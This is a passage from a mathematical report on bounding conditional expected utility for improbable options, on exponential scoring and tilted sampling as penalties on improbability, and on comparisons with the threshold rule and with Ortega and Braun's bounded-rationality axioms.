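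Hölder's inequality extends the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to higher powers. For any q greater than 1, it gives E[|X − μ| × I] ≤ (E[|X − μ|^q])^(1/q) × p^(1 − 1/q), and dividing by p gives the *moment bound*:

E[X|A] ≤ μ + (E[|X − μ|^q] / p)^(1/q).

With q = 2, this bound is s/√p, which is close to the variance bound when p is small. Higher powers make the bound grow more slowly as p shrinks, if the average on the right is finite. For a normal variable, the average fourth power of the deviation is 3s⁴, so the excess at p = 0.01 is at most 4.16s, compared with 9.95s from the variance bound. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) uses this argument with even powers.

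A near-converse also holds, as *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) shows. Suppose that the excess of every event is at most C × (1/p)^(1/q) for some constant C. The event that X is at least t above average has an excess of at least t, so its probability is at most (C/t)^q. The same argument applied to low values limits the other tail, so all moments of order below q are finite. Assuming that rare conditions cannot raise the expectation too much is therefore nearly the same as assuming that extreme values are rare.

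### The exponential bound

A stronger assumption is that the exponential moment E[exp(λX)] is finite for some positive λ. The proof of the resulting bound has three steps.

1. The exponential curve bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality exp(λE[X|A]) ≤ E[exp(λX)|A].
2. Since exp(λX) is never negative, the non-negative bound gives E[exp(λX)|A] ≤ E[exp(λX)] / p.
3. Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the *exponential bound*:

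E[X|A] ≤ (1/λ) × (log E[exp(λX)] + log(1/p)).

O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) prove the bound this way in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, with τ in place of 1/λ. Rearranging the bound shows that the logarithm of the exponential score, λE[X|A] + log p, is at most log E[exp(λX)], which is the same for every option.

For p below 1, no finite X reaches the exponential bound at a fixed λ. Equality in the first step would require X to be constant throughout A, and equality in the second would require exp(λX) to be zero outside A. But X can get arbitrarily close to the bound if it is constant inside A and low enough everywhere else.

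Another proof explains where the term log(1/p) comes from. The *relative entropy* of a distribution Q from the chooser's model P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between Q's probabilities and P's. It is zero if Q and P agree and grows as they diverge. A result usually credited to Donsker and Varadhan implies that, for every Q for which these quantities are finite,

λ × (average of X under Q) ≤ log E[exp(λX)] + (relative entropy of Q from P).

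Conditioning on A multiplies the probability of every world in A by 1/p and sets all other probabilities to zero. The relative entropy of the conditional distribution with respect to P is therefore log(1/p), and substituting this gives the exponential bound again. *LITE* (2025), a paper on estimating the probability that each option is best, gives the full derivation.

### Sub-Gaussian variables

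To turn the exponential bound into a number, the chooser needs to know something about the exponential moment. A common assumption is that X is *sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that its extreme values are no more likely than those of some normal distribution. The usual definition, which *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) takes from a textbook by Rigollet and Hütter, is for a variable with average zero. Applied to X − μ, it requires that

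E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ.

A normal variable with standard deviation s satisfies this with equality. For other variables, the parameter s is at least the standard deviation.

Substituting the assumption into the exponential bound limits the excess to λs²/2 + log(1/p)/λ. The first term increases with λ and the second decreases. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2 log(1/p))/s, which gives

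E[X|A] ≤ μ + s × √(2 log(1/p)).

O'Donoghue and Lattimore stress that this holds for a normal X "no matter how X and A are related". This matters because they use it to bound the expected value of the best of several uncertain options. A is then the event that a particular option is the best, which depends on the values of all the others. If K options have independent normal values with average zero and the same standard deviation s, each is the best with probability 1/K, and the expected value of the best is at most s√(2 log K), which is 3.03s for 100 options.

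*Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) bounds E[X × I] for sub-Gaussian variables by choosing a threshold that depends on p. Dividing by p gives a bound that grows like √(log(2/p)), so the argument does not depend on Jensen's inequality alone.

Every variable with a limited range is sub-Gaussian. By Hoeffding's lemma, which *Model-free Methods for Event History Analysis and Efficient Adjustment* (2025) proves in a conditional form, an X that lies between a and b has a parameter of at most (b − a)/2. The excess is therefore at most (b − a) × √(log(1/p)/2). This bound doesn't help with rare events, because once p is below about 0.135 it exceeds b − a, and X can never be that far above its average.

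The lemma becomes useful when X is a sum of many independent parts, because the squares of their parameters add up. Suppose utility is the sum of 100 independent parts, each between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5. Each part has a parameter of at most 0.5, so the total has a parameter of at most 5. Given an event of probability one in a million, the expected total is at most 50 + 5 × 5.26, or about 76. The range alone gives a bound of 100, and the variance bound with a standard deviation of 5 is about 5,050.

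### The sharp bound

If the chooser knows the whole distribution of X, she can find the exact maximum by putting the best worlds into A until their total probability is p. To prove that no other event does better, let t be the cutoff. Values above t have a total probability of at most p, and values of t or more have a total probability of at least p. For any event A of probability p,

E[X × I] = t × p + E[(X − t) × I].

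The product (X − t) × I is never larger than X − t when X is above t, and never larger than zero otherwise. So

E[X|A] ≤ t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / p.

The right-hand side is the average of the top p fraction of X. An event reaches this *sharp bound* if it contains every world where X is above the cutoff for that fraction and none where X is below it. If several worlds are tied at the cutoff, the event needs just enough of them to bring its probability to p. In a model with only a few worlds, there may be no event with probability exactly p.

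In finance, where X is usually a loss, this quantity is called the *expected shortfall* or *conditional value at risk*, and the cutoff t is called the *value at risk*. A bank might use expected shortfall to estimate its average loss in the worst 1% of cases. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) defines expected shortfall at a confidence level α as the average of the values at risk for all levels from α to 1. In this section's notation, α is 1 − p.

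For a normal variable, the conditional expectation given an option of probability p can exceed the overall average by at most sh/p, where s is the standard deviation and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff that the variable exceeds with probability p. At p = 0.01, the cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the average and the height is 0.0267, so the maximum excess is 2.67 standard deviations.

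### Entropic value at risk

The exponential bound holds for every λ with a finite exponential moment, so the chooser can use whichever λ makes it lowest. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced the resulting quantity as a measure of financial risk. With the sign convention used here, which is also that of *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), the *entropic value at risk* is the lowest value over all positive λ of

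(1/λ) × log(E[exp(λX)] / p).

Entropic value at risk is never below expected shortfall. The exponential bound applies to every event of probability p, including one that contains the best worlds, so its value at each λ is at least the average of the top p fraction. The lowest of these values must be too. (If ties prevent such an event from existing, one can split the tied worlds without changing the distribution of X.)

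Relative entropy explains the gap between expected shortfall and entropic value at risk. Expected shortfall is the highest average of X you can get by reweighting the worlds without multiplying any probability by more than 1/p. Entropic value at risk is the highest average under any reweighting whose relative entropy is at most log(1/p). Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the factors by which the probabilities change, taken under the new probabilities, so it cannot exceed log(1/p) if no factor exceeds 1/p. The second set of reweightings therefore contains the first and is usually much larger. It includes, for example, distributions that favour the best worlds smoothly instead of cutting off at t.

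Ahmadi-Javid shows that a broad class of optimization problems that are intractable with expected shortfall can be solved efficiently with entropic value at risk, the looser measure. Entropic value at risk also responds to more of the distribution. Expected shortfall stays the same if X improves slightly in worlds well below the cutoff. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, report that entropic value at risk is strictly monotone for a broad class that includes all continuous distributions. So for these distributions, raising X in some worlds and lowering it in none always raises the measure.

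For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation s, the lowest exponential bound on the conditional expectation given an event of probability p is exactly μ + s√(2 log(1/p)). The table compares this bound with the others, showing how far each exceeds the mean in standard deviations. The moment bound uses the fourth power.

| Probability p | Sharp bound | Exponential bound | Moment bound | Variance bound |
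|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 2.34 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 4.16 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 13.2 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 5.26 | 41.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 6.16 | 6.44 | 234 | 31,600 |

The variance bound can be lower than the exponential bound for common events, such as those with p = 0.5. For rare events, it is far too high for a normal distribution because it must also hold for the two-valued distribution described earlier. The exponential bound is 14% above the sharp bound at p = 0.01 and 6% above it at p = 0.000001. *LITE* proves that the ratio of these two bounds approaches 1 as p goes to zero.

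A very likely option's conditional expectation must be close to the overall average. *Resilience* shows that if an event has probability 0.99, the conditional expectation given the event differs from the average by only 1/99 as much as the conditional expectation given its complement. For a normal utility, the difference for the likely event is at most 0.027 standard deviations. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) combines this relation with the exponential bound to limit how far discarding a small event can move an average. So when a chooser is nearly certain to take one option, the plain rule compares that option's expectation with others that can be much further from her overall average.

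### How the tails change the growth

Without an assumption about exponential moments, the excess can grow like a power of 1/p. Suppose X is at least 1 and exceeds any larger t with probability 1/t³. Then X has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, but its exponential moments are infinite for every positive λ. The average of its top p fraction is 1.5 × (1/p)^(1/3), so the maximum excess is about 6.3 standard deviations at p = 0.01 and about 171 at p = 0.000001.

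An exponential distribution with an average of 1 is an intermediate case. Its exponential moment is finite only for λ below 1, so it is not sub-Gaussian. The maximum excess is exactly log(1/p), which is 4.6 standard deviations at p = 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* derives the entropic value at risk for this distribution and several others. For the exponential distribution, that value exceeds the average by 6.6 at p = 0.01 and 16.7 at one in a million.

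For sub-Gaussian variables, the bound grows more slowly, as the square root of log(1/p). Making a condition 10,000 times rarer, from 0.01 to one in a million, raises the exponential bound from 3.03s to 5.26s, but would multiply the variance bound by about 100. Conversely, if X is sub-Gaussian and an option's conditional expectation is 5s above average, the option's probability can be at most exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

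The moment bound can produce both kinds of growth. For any fixed q, it grows like a power of 1/p. But a normal variable has finite moments of every order, so q can increase as the event becomes rarer. With q close to 2 log(1/p), the moment bound for a normal variable also grows like s√(2 log(1/p)). Slow growth therefore depends on all the moments having limits that don't increase too quickly with q.

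These assumptions concern the chooser's own model, and she may have little observational evidence for them. A thousand ordinary outcomes may fit both a normal distribution and one with much heavier tails, yet the two can imply very different limits for a one-in-a-million condition. If she wrongly assumes normal tails, the exponential bound will be too low for the true distribution.

A maximum on X gives a more secure limit, because no conditional expectation can exceed it, however rare the condition. According to *Risk-Aware Robotics*, entropic value at risk approaches the highest attainable value of X as p goes to zero. If utility is unbounded, no finite limit holds for all positive probabilities.

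Under the corresponding assumptions about low values, all of the arguments except the bound for non-negative X also apply to −X, so they also limit how far a conditional expectation can fall below the overall average.

### What a bound leaves open

In the lucky-world example, worlds with utility 0.9 have a total probability of 0.0099, so they make up all of the best 0.0001 of the distribution. An event with probability 0.0001 therefore cannot have a conditional expectation above 0.9, and R's 0.8 is within that limit. The entropic value at risk is also 0.9, whereas the variance bound is about 3.58 and the non-negative bound is about 6,030.

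The limit of 0.9 is the same whether R causes the good results or is only correlated with them. Suppose instead that R yields 0.8 in every world, and that the chooser takes it at random 1 time in 10,000, whether or not the world is lucky. N still yields 0.9 in lucky worlds and 0.6 in others. We can make lucky worlds very slightly rarer than before, so that every combination of option and utility has exactly the same probability as in the original example. The option probabilities, conditional expectations and bounds are therefore the same too. But always taking R would now give her 0.8 on average, compared with about 0.603 for always taking N. In the original example, always taking R would give her only 0.503.

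## Exponential scoring as a price on improbability

Under the exponential bound, the limit on an option's conditional expectation rises by log(1/p)/λ as the option's probability falls from 1 to p. Exponential scoring subtracts exactly this amount from each option's conditional expectation before comparing them. An improbable option can still win, but only if its conditional expectation is high enough to make up for the larger subtraction.

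The *exponential score* of an option a is

P(a) × exp(λE[U|a]),

where λ is a positive number that the chooser fixes in advance. She takes the option with the highest score. Logarithms preserve order, so she can equally compare the log scores, λE[U|a] + log P(a). Dividing the log score by λ puts it in units of utility:

E[U|a] − (1/λ) × log(1/P(a)).

### What improbability costs

The subtracted term is a penalty for improbability. It is zero for an option she was certain to take, and it grows by (log 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, each time an option's probability halves. With λ = 10, each halving adds 0.069 units of expected utility to the penalty, and an option with a probability of one in a million has a penalty of 1.38 units.

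Suppose she has three options, and λ is 10.

| Option | Option probability | Conditional expectation | Charge | Expectation minus charge | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.011 | 0.589 | 5.89 |
| b | 0.0999 | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.420 | 4.20 |
| c | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.921 | −0.021 | −0.21 |

She takes c under the plain rule. Exponential scoring leads her to take a instead, because c's expectation is only 0.30 higher than a's, while its penalty for improbability is 0.91 higher.

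As λ grows, the penalties for improbability shrink towards zero and exponential scoring approaches the plain rule, at least for options with positive probability. As λ approaches zero, the penalties outweigh everything else and the chooser takes the most probable option. The choice need not change gradually between these extremes. In the table, the most probable option, a, has the highest score until λ reaches about 30, when the least probable option, c, overtakes it. Option b never comes first, because it would need a λ of about 44 to beat a, and by then c is well ahead of both.

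In the lucky-world example, R's conditional expectation is 0.197 higher than N's, but R has a probability of only 0.0001. With λ = 10, R's penalty for improbability is 0.92, which outweighs that advantage, so she takes N. She would take R only if λ were above about 47.

For an option with probability zero, the formula gives zero times an undefined number. If the exponential moment E[exp(λU)] is finite, it makes sense to set the score to zero. By Jensen's inequality, an option's score is at most the part of E[exp(λU)] that comes from the worlds in which she takes that option, and this part shrinks to zero as the option's probability does. The parts for all the options add up to E[exp(λU)], so the sum of all the scores is also at most E[exp(λU)].

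### Why the score is exponential

A utility scale has no natural zero. If the student deciding whether to study adds 10 to the utility of every world, she still prefers the same worlds by the same margins, so her ranking of the options should not change.

The simplest penalty for improbability, P(a) × E[U|a], fails this test. Suppose the student gives herself a 1% chance of studying. The product is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for studying and 0.99 × (−0.6) = −0.594 for not studying, so studying ranks first. If she adds 10 to every utility, the products become 0.101 and 9.306, and not studying ranks first. Also, when an option's expectation is negative, making the option less probable raises its score. An option with an expectation of −0.6 scores −0.594 at a probability of 0.99 but −0.006 at 0.01.

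Suppose an agent ranks options by P(a) × f(E[U|a]), where f is continuous and positive. This penalty for improbability is acceptable only if adding any constant c to all utilities leaves the ranking unchanged.

1. For any two expectations x and y, we can find option probabilities p and q that make the options tie, so that p × f(x) = q × f(y).
2. The tie must survive when she adds c, so p × f(x + c) = q × f(y + c). Dividing this equation by the one in step 1 gives f(x + c)/f(x) = f(y + c)/f(y).
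3. Setting y = 0 gives f(x + c) = f(x) × f(c)/f(0).
4. If g(x) is the logarithm of f(x)/f(0), then g(x + c) = g(x) + g(c). The only continuous functions with this property have the form g(x) = λx, so f(x) = f(0) × exp(λx).

The factor f(0) is the same for every option, so we can drop it. Higher expectations count in an option's favour only if λ is positive.

The unit of utility is as arbitrary as the zero, but changing the unit requires adjusting λ. If she doubles all utilities, she must halve λ to keep the same ranking. No choice of f avoids this, because the shift test leaves only exponentials, and an exponential with a fixed λ gives the same ranking on every scale only if λ is zero, which would mean ignoring utility altogether.

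The derivation assumes that she multiplies by P(a). If she instead subtracted some other function of the option's probability from its expectation, a shift would still leave the ranking unchanged. The same is true of the threshold rule, under which she discards options below a fixed probability and applies the plain rule to the rest.

One argument for making the penalty logarithmic is that it adds up over the steps of a plan. Suppose a plan has two steps, the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.1 given the first, so that the whole plan has probability 0.01. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0.23 for each step and 0.46 for the plan, so the total is the same whether she evaluates the plan as a whole or step by step. A penalty proportional to 1/P(a) would not add up this way. This is a reason to prefer a logarithm if she plans in steps, but it gives her little reason to prefer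 one in a single choice.

### Sigmoids and powers

The same formula appears in an online discussion of Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a post about priorities in AI research. A commenter describes an agent that takes action a with probability proportional to p(a)e^E[U|a], where p is a prior distribution over its actions. These probabilities are proportional to the exponential scores with λ = 1. The commenter later adds a "rationality parameter" that plays the role of λ. The commenter uses the formula to model agents with limited computing power, which don't always take the best action, and not to deal with misleading expectations for improbable options.

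The commenter compares this formula with another participant's, p(a)E[sigmoid(U)|a]. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The other participant used it to fit unbounded utility functions into a framework that normally works only with random variables. The commenter prefers the exponential because it gives equal weight to equally probable actions with the same expected utility, whereas the sigmoid version depends on more than the expected utility.

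For example, the standard sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−U)) gives an average of 0.5 to both a sure utility of 0 and an even gamble on −2 or 2, so the two options tie if they are equally probable. Adding 2 to every utility gives the sure option 0.88 and the gamble 0.74, while subtracting 2 from the original utilities gives them 0.12 and 0.26. The sigmoid version therefore fails the shift test even when the options are equally probable, because it favours caution when utilities are high and gambling when they are low.

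The commenter also mentions choosing in proportion to a power of E[U|a]. Combined with the option's probability, this gives P(a) × E[U|a]^n, which makes sense as a penalty if expectations are never negative. Halving an option's probability lowers its score as much as reducing its expected utility by a fixed proportion, rather than by a fixed amount. With n = 2, the expectation has to be about 41% higher to compensate. Doubling all utilities leaves this ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. An option with probability 0.75 and expectation 1 scores 0.75, and one with probability 0.25 and expectation 2 scores 1. Adding 1 to every utility changes the scores to 3 and 2.25, reversing the ranking. A power is therefore suitable only if utility has a meaningful zero, as the number of lives saved does.

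### Inside or outside the expectation

To compute the exponential score, she averages the utilities and then applies the exponential. If she instead applies the exponential to each world's utility before averaging, she gets P(a) × E[exp(λU)|a], which can rank options differently.

Suppose λ is 10 and she has two equally probable options: one gives a utility of 0.6 for certain, and the other is a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 1. With the exponential outside the expectation, the sure option gets e^6, or about 403. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so it gets e^5, or about 148, and she takes the sure option. With the exponential inside the expectation, the sure option gets the same score, but the gamble gets the average of e^0 and e^10, which is about 11,014. She then takes the gamble, and would prefer it to any sure utility below about 0.93.

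By Jensen's inequality, putting the exponential inside the expectation never lowers an option's score, and it raises it more when the option's outcomes are more spread out. If utility given option a is normal with variance v, this is equivalent to adding λv/2 to the option's conditional expectation. For other distributions, this is a good approximation when λ is small.

The inside version is used in planning as inference. The chooser imagines an event called "success", whose probability in each world is proportional to exp(λU), and works out how probable each option is given success. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(a) × E[exp(λU)|a]. But conditioning on success changes her beliefs about her luck as well as about her choice. In the example, the gamble yields 1 with probability 0.5, but given both that she gambles and that "success" occurs, the probability that it yields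 1 is 0.99995.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on agents that learn from rewards, warns that an agent planning this way may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. The agent's plan assumes more control over its environment than it is likely to have. To fix this, the tutorial optimizes only the agent's choices and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

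*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards. When an exponential is used as the probability of success, an option's value is its expected reward plus a bonus equal to the variance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. At γ = 0.95, the bonus is 20 times the variance. The exponential also exceeds 1 for every positive reward, so it isn't a true probability, but this doesn't harm the inference. The paper bases its own method on a sigmoid.

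Other researchers want this optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more weight to favourable sequences of events when several agents learn together. But a chooser worried about misleadingly high expectations does not want another source of optimism, so she should apply the exponential outside the expectation.

Keeping the exponential outside the expectation takes some care in a program that works by sampling. In the discussion of Gooen and Shovelain's post, the commenter points out that the obvious program, which draws an action and one possible world and weights the pair by e^U, suffers from "wishful thinking" because it puts the exponential inside. Averaging the utilities of several worlds before applying the exponential reduces the problem, but no fixed number of worlds removes it completely.

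The commenter's solution is to make the number of worlds random. The program draws an option from P and a number n from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. It then draws n worlds in which the chooser takes that option, and weights the option by the product of their utilities, which must not be negative. For a fixed n, the average weight is E[U|a]^n. If the Poisson distribution has mean λ, averaging over n gives

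e^(−λ) × (1 + λE[U|a] + λ²E[U|a]²/2 + …) = e^(−λ) × exp(λE[U|a]).

The factor e^(−λ) is the same for every option, so the program chooses in proportion to the exponential score.

### Tilted sampling

In this report, *tilted sampling* means choosing an option at random in proportion to its exponential score. The chooser starts with her option probabilities and tilts them towards options with higher expectations, hence the name. At λ = 10, the scores of a, b and c are about 363, 66.4 and 0.81, so her chances of taking them are 0.844, 0.154 and 0.002. The chances change with λ as follows.

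| λ | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.154 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 0.417 | 0.207 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.994 |

Tilted sampling is the best policy for a chooser who wants a high expectation but pays for departing from her option probabilities. Suppose she can take each option a with any probability Q(a) she likes, and wants to maximize

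(sum of Q(a) × E[U|a]) − (1/λ) × (sum of Q(a) × log(Q(a)/P(a))).

The second sum is the relative entropy of Q from P, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find the best Q, let Z be the sum of all the exponential scores and let T(a) be option a's score divided by Z, which is its chance under tilted sampling. Then λE[U|a] = log T(a) + log Z − log P(a). Substituting this into the objective cancels log P(a) and leaves

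(1/λ) × (log Z − relative entropy of Q from T).

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only if Q equals T. Tilted sampling is therefore the only policy that reaches the maximum, (log Z)/λ. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a paper on assisting people with limited rationality, derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier, assuming that every option has positive prior probability.

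This objective also explains the rule of taking the top scorer. If she takes option a for certain, the relative entropy is log(1/P(a)), and the objective equals E[U|a] minus the penalty. The top scorer is therefore the best she can do without randomizing. In the table of three options, taking a for certain gives 0.589, tilted sampling with λ = 10 gives 0.606, and following her option probabilities, which incurs no penalty, gives 0.605. Most of the advantage of tilted sampling over taking a comes from avoiding the penalty for certainty, and only a little from better expectations.

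The exponential ends up inside the expectation if we let her change too much, by reweighting individual worlds and not only her options. The best distribution then gives each world a probability proportional to P(w) × exp(λU(w)). Summing over the worlds in which she takes option a gives a total proportional to P(a) × E[exp(λU)|a]. She has changed how likely each outcome is within an option, as well as how likely she is to take that option. The exponential stays outside if she can change only the probabilities of her options and the worlds within each option keep their relative probabilities.

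When all the options are equally probable beforehand, tilted sampling reduces to *logit choice*, a standard model of imperfect choice in economics. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the version with a prior as a generalization of logit choice. With λ = 10, a logit chooser would take c with probability 0.88, but because of the prior, tilted sampling would take it with probability 0.002.

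A simple search procedure also produces tilted sampling. The chooser draws an option from her option probabilities and accepts it with probability exp(λ(E[U|a] − 0.9)), where 0.9 is the highest expectation available. If she rejects it, she draws again. For the three options, this takes about 19 draws on average with λ = 10 and about 3,750 with λ = 30. As λ grows further, the average approaches 10,000, the number of draws needed to find c by chance. A high λ requires many draws because good but improbable options rarely come up.

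### Ortega and Braun's axioms

The effort that search takes is close to the original motivation for this kind of rule. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, study choosers who cannot deliberate indefinitely. They start from the probabilities of a system's behavior and interpret more probable events as ones the system finds more desirable. They then look for a utility that depends only on an event's probability and satisfies three axioms.

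- Utilities are real numbers.
- Up to a constant, the utility of A and B together is the utility of A plus the utility of B given A.
- A more probable event has a higher utility.

Only a logarithm satisfies these axioms. Suppose each of n events has probability p given the ones before it, so together they have probability p^n. If f(p) is the utility of an event with probability p and we set the constant to zero, the second axiom gives f(p^n) = n × f(p). With the third axiom, an argument like Claude Shannon's for his measure of information then shows that f(p) is a positive multiple of log p. If we call the multiplier 1/λ, the utility implied by an option's probability is (1/λ) × log P(a), which is the negative of its charge.

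Tilting follows from adding utilities. When the system acquires a new goal, an option's total utility is its old utility plus a new utility from that goal. Adding utilities multiplies probabilities, so the option's new probability is proportional to P(a) × exp(λ × new utility). When an action's results are uncertain, Ortega and Braun keep the environment's probabilities fixed and put the expected utility in the exponent, as in the exponential score.

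Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, allow a separate parameter μ for the environment. If only the outcomes carry utility, the chance of an option is proportional to

P(a) × (E[exp(μU)|a])^(λ/μ).

As μ approaches zero, this becomes the exponential score. When μ = λ, it becomes the inside version. A chooser with any positive μ is called risk-seeking because it treats the environment's move as if it were its own. A negative μ makes the chooser cautious, and as μ approaches negative infinity, it judges each option by its worst possible outcome.

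The axioms give the formula a principled basis, but I don't think they justify using it against misleading expectations. The third axiom is the weakest. Rain tomorrow may be both likely and unwelcome, so probability is a poor guide to desirability for anything the chooser doesn't control. Even the probabilities of her own options may not reflect what she wants. In the version of the lucky-world example with a hidden cue, R is improbable because the cue rarely has any effect, which is unrelated to how much she likes R.

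The penalty also has a different purpose in Ortega and Braun's theory, where it represents the resources needed to change behaviour. They compare these to the work of compressing a gas. If changing behaviour required no resources, λ would be infinite and the chooser would maximize expected utility without any penalty. But the conditional expectation of a very improbable option would still be just as misleading.

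The expectation itself can also differ, because Ortega and Braun's 2010 paper treats the chooser's own action as an intervention, which gives her information about what will happen next but not about the past. Suppose the luck in the lucky-world example is settled before she chooses. She would then learn nothing from taking R about whether the world is lucky, so R's expected utility would be 0.503 instead of 0.8. She would prefer N, with 0.603, even without a penalty for improbability.

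## What exponential scoring costs

Exponential scoring makes a chooser less likely to pick an improbable option, but she sometimes has to accept a lower conditional expectation. λ sets guaranteed limits on how much conditional expectation she can lose and how improbable her choice can be, but a λ that makes one limit tight makes the other very loose.

### The two guarantees

Let s be the option with the highest exponential score, and let a be any other option with positive probability. Since s has the highest log score,

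λE[U|s] + log P(s) ≥ λE[U|a] + log P(a).

Rearranging gives

E[U|a] − E[U|s] ≤ (1/λ) × log(P(s)/P(a)) ≤ (1/λ) × log(1/P(a)),

where the last step holds because P(s) is at most 1. This is the *accuracy guarantee*. If a is the option with the highest conditional expectation, the left-hand side is the accuracy loss, so the loss never exceeds that option's penalty for improbability. With λ = 10, for example, an option with a probability of 0.01 can be at most 0.46 better than the chosen one.

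If a is more probable than s, the logarithm in the middle expression is negative, so s must have the higher expectation. She therefore never takes an option when a more probable one has at least as high an expectation.

The same inequality limits how improbable her choice can be. Let m be the most probable option, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. No two conditional expectations differ by more than R, so putting m in place of a gives log P(s) ≥ log P(m) − λR. Therefore

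P(s) ≥ exp(−λR) × P(m).

This is the *floor guarantee*. With n options, P(m) is at least 1/n, so the probability floor is at least exp(−λR)/n.

Raising λ improves the accuracy guarantee but weakens the floor guarantee. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and she wants to lose at most 0.1 against every option with a probability of 0.01 or more. Then log(100)/λ must be at most 0.1, so λ must be at least about 46. At that value, exp(−λ) is about 10^−20, so the floor guarantee allows her to take an option 10^20 times less probable than the most probable one. Halving the possible loss to 0.05 doubles the required λ, and the floor guarantee then allows an option 10^40 times less probable.

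A better proof could not tighten either limit much, because both are nearly exact. With λ still at 46.05, she chooses an option with probability 0.99 and expectation 0.5 over one with probability 0.01 and expectation 0.599, and loses 0.099. She also chooses an option with expectation 1 and a probability of only 2 × 10^−20 over an almost certain option with expectation 0.

Tilted sampling, in which she draws an option with probability proportional to its score, has similar limits. It maximizes expected utility minus a relative-entropy penalty. Taking a for certain would give E[U|a] − (1/λ) × log(1/P(a)) by that measure, so tilted sampling gives at least as much. Because the penalty is never negative, her expected utility is at least that high too, so the accuracy guarantee holds on average. There is no floor, because she can draw any option that has positive probability, but tilting never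 multiplies an option's probability by more than exp(λR).

The possible loss adds up over a sequence of choices. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) considers an agent that incurs a relative-entropy penalty at each of up to H steps. In this report's notation, the penalized optimum is at most (H/λ) × log(1/p) below the unpenalized one, where p is the lowest probability that the agent's starting distribution assigns to any available action. With λ = 46.05, p = 0.01 and ten steps, this bound is 1, which is uninformative if total utility ranges from 0 to 1.

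### The threshold rule

The threshold rule, which applies the plain rule only to options at or above a fixed probability limit, avoids this conflict between accuracy and probability. With a limit of 0.01, her choice has a probability of at least 0.01, instead of a guaranteed minimum near 10^−20. She also loses nothing compared with any other option that meets the limit.

However, the threshold rule gives no guarantee against options below the limit. The table shows the most she can lose for different probabilities of the best option when utilities run from 0 to 1.

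| Probability of the best option | Exponential scoring, λ = 46.05 | Threshold rule, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10^−12 | 0.60 | 1 |

The jump at the limit is hard to justify. If the limit is 0.01, an option with probability 0.0101 counts in full, while one with probability 0.0099 is ignored, however good it is. Few people can predict their own choices precisely enough for that difference to mean anything. The limit can also exclude every option. If she has 200 equally probable options, each has a probability of 0.005, so none meets the limit. To be sure that at least one of n options remains, she has to set the limit no higher than 1/n.

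Philosophers have proposed a similar rule for improbable outcomes rather than improbable options. Smith and Monton advocate a version that Beckstead and Thomas discuss under the name "Nicolausian discounting". Someone who follows it ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, so she also has to choose the threshold.

### Options that no λ selects

In the earlier three-option example, option a has probability 0.9 and expectation 0.60, b has 0.0999 and 0.65, and c has 0.0001 and 0.90. Option b looks like a reasonable compromise, since it has a higher expectation than a and is 999 times as probable as c. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent chooses b.

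With exponential scoring she never takes b, and as λ increases she moves directly from a to c at about 30.35.

The reason is visible on a graph where each option is a point, with the logarithm of its probability on the horizontal axis and its conditional expectation on the vertical axis. All points with the same log score lie on a straight line with slope −1/λ. She finds the top scorer by sliding this line upwards until only one option is left on it and none is above it. That option must be on the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that passes through or above every point and never bends upwards.

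The envelope is a straight line between a and c. At b's probability, the line's height is about 0.672, but b's expectation is only 0.65, so every straight line through b passes below a or c. If b's expectation were 0.68, b would be on the envelope, and she would choose it with λ = 30.

The threshold rule does not have this gap. It can select any option that is better than every more probable option, because the chooser can set the limit to that option's probability. Tilted sampling sometimes produces b, but b is not the most likely draw at any λ.

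The gap also weakens the complaint that the threshold rule jumps, because her choice can also jump under exponential scoring. Near λ = 30.35, where two options score equally, a tiny change in λ moves her from the one with probability 0.9 to the one with probability 0.0001.

### Splitting an option

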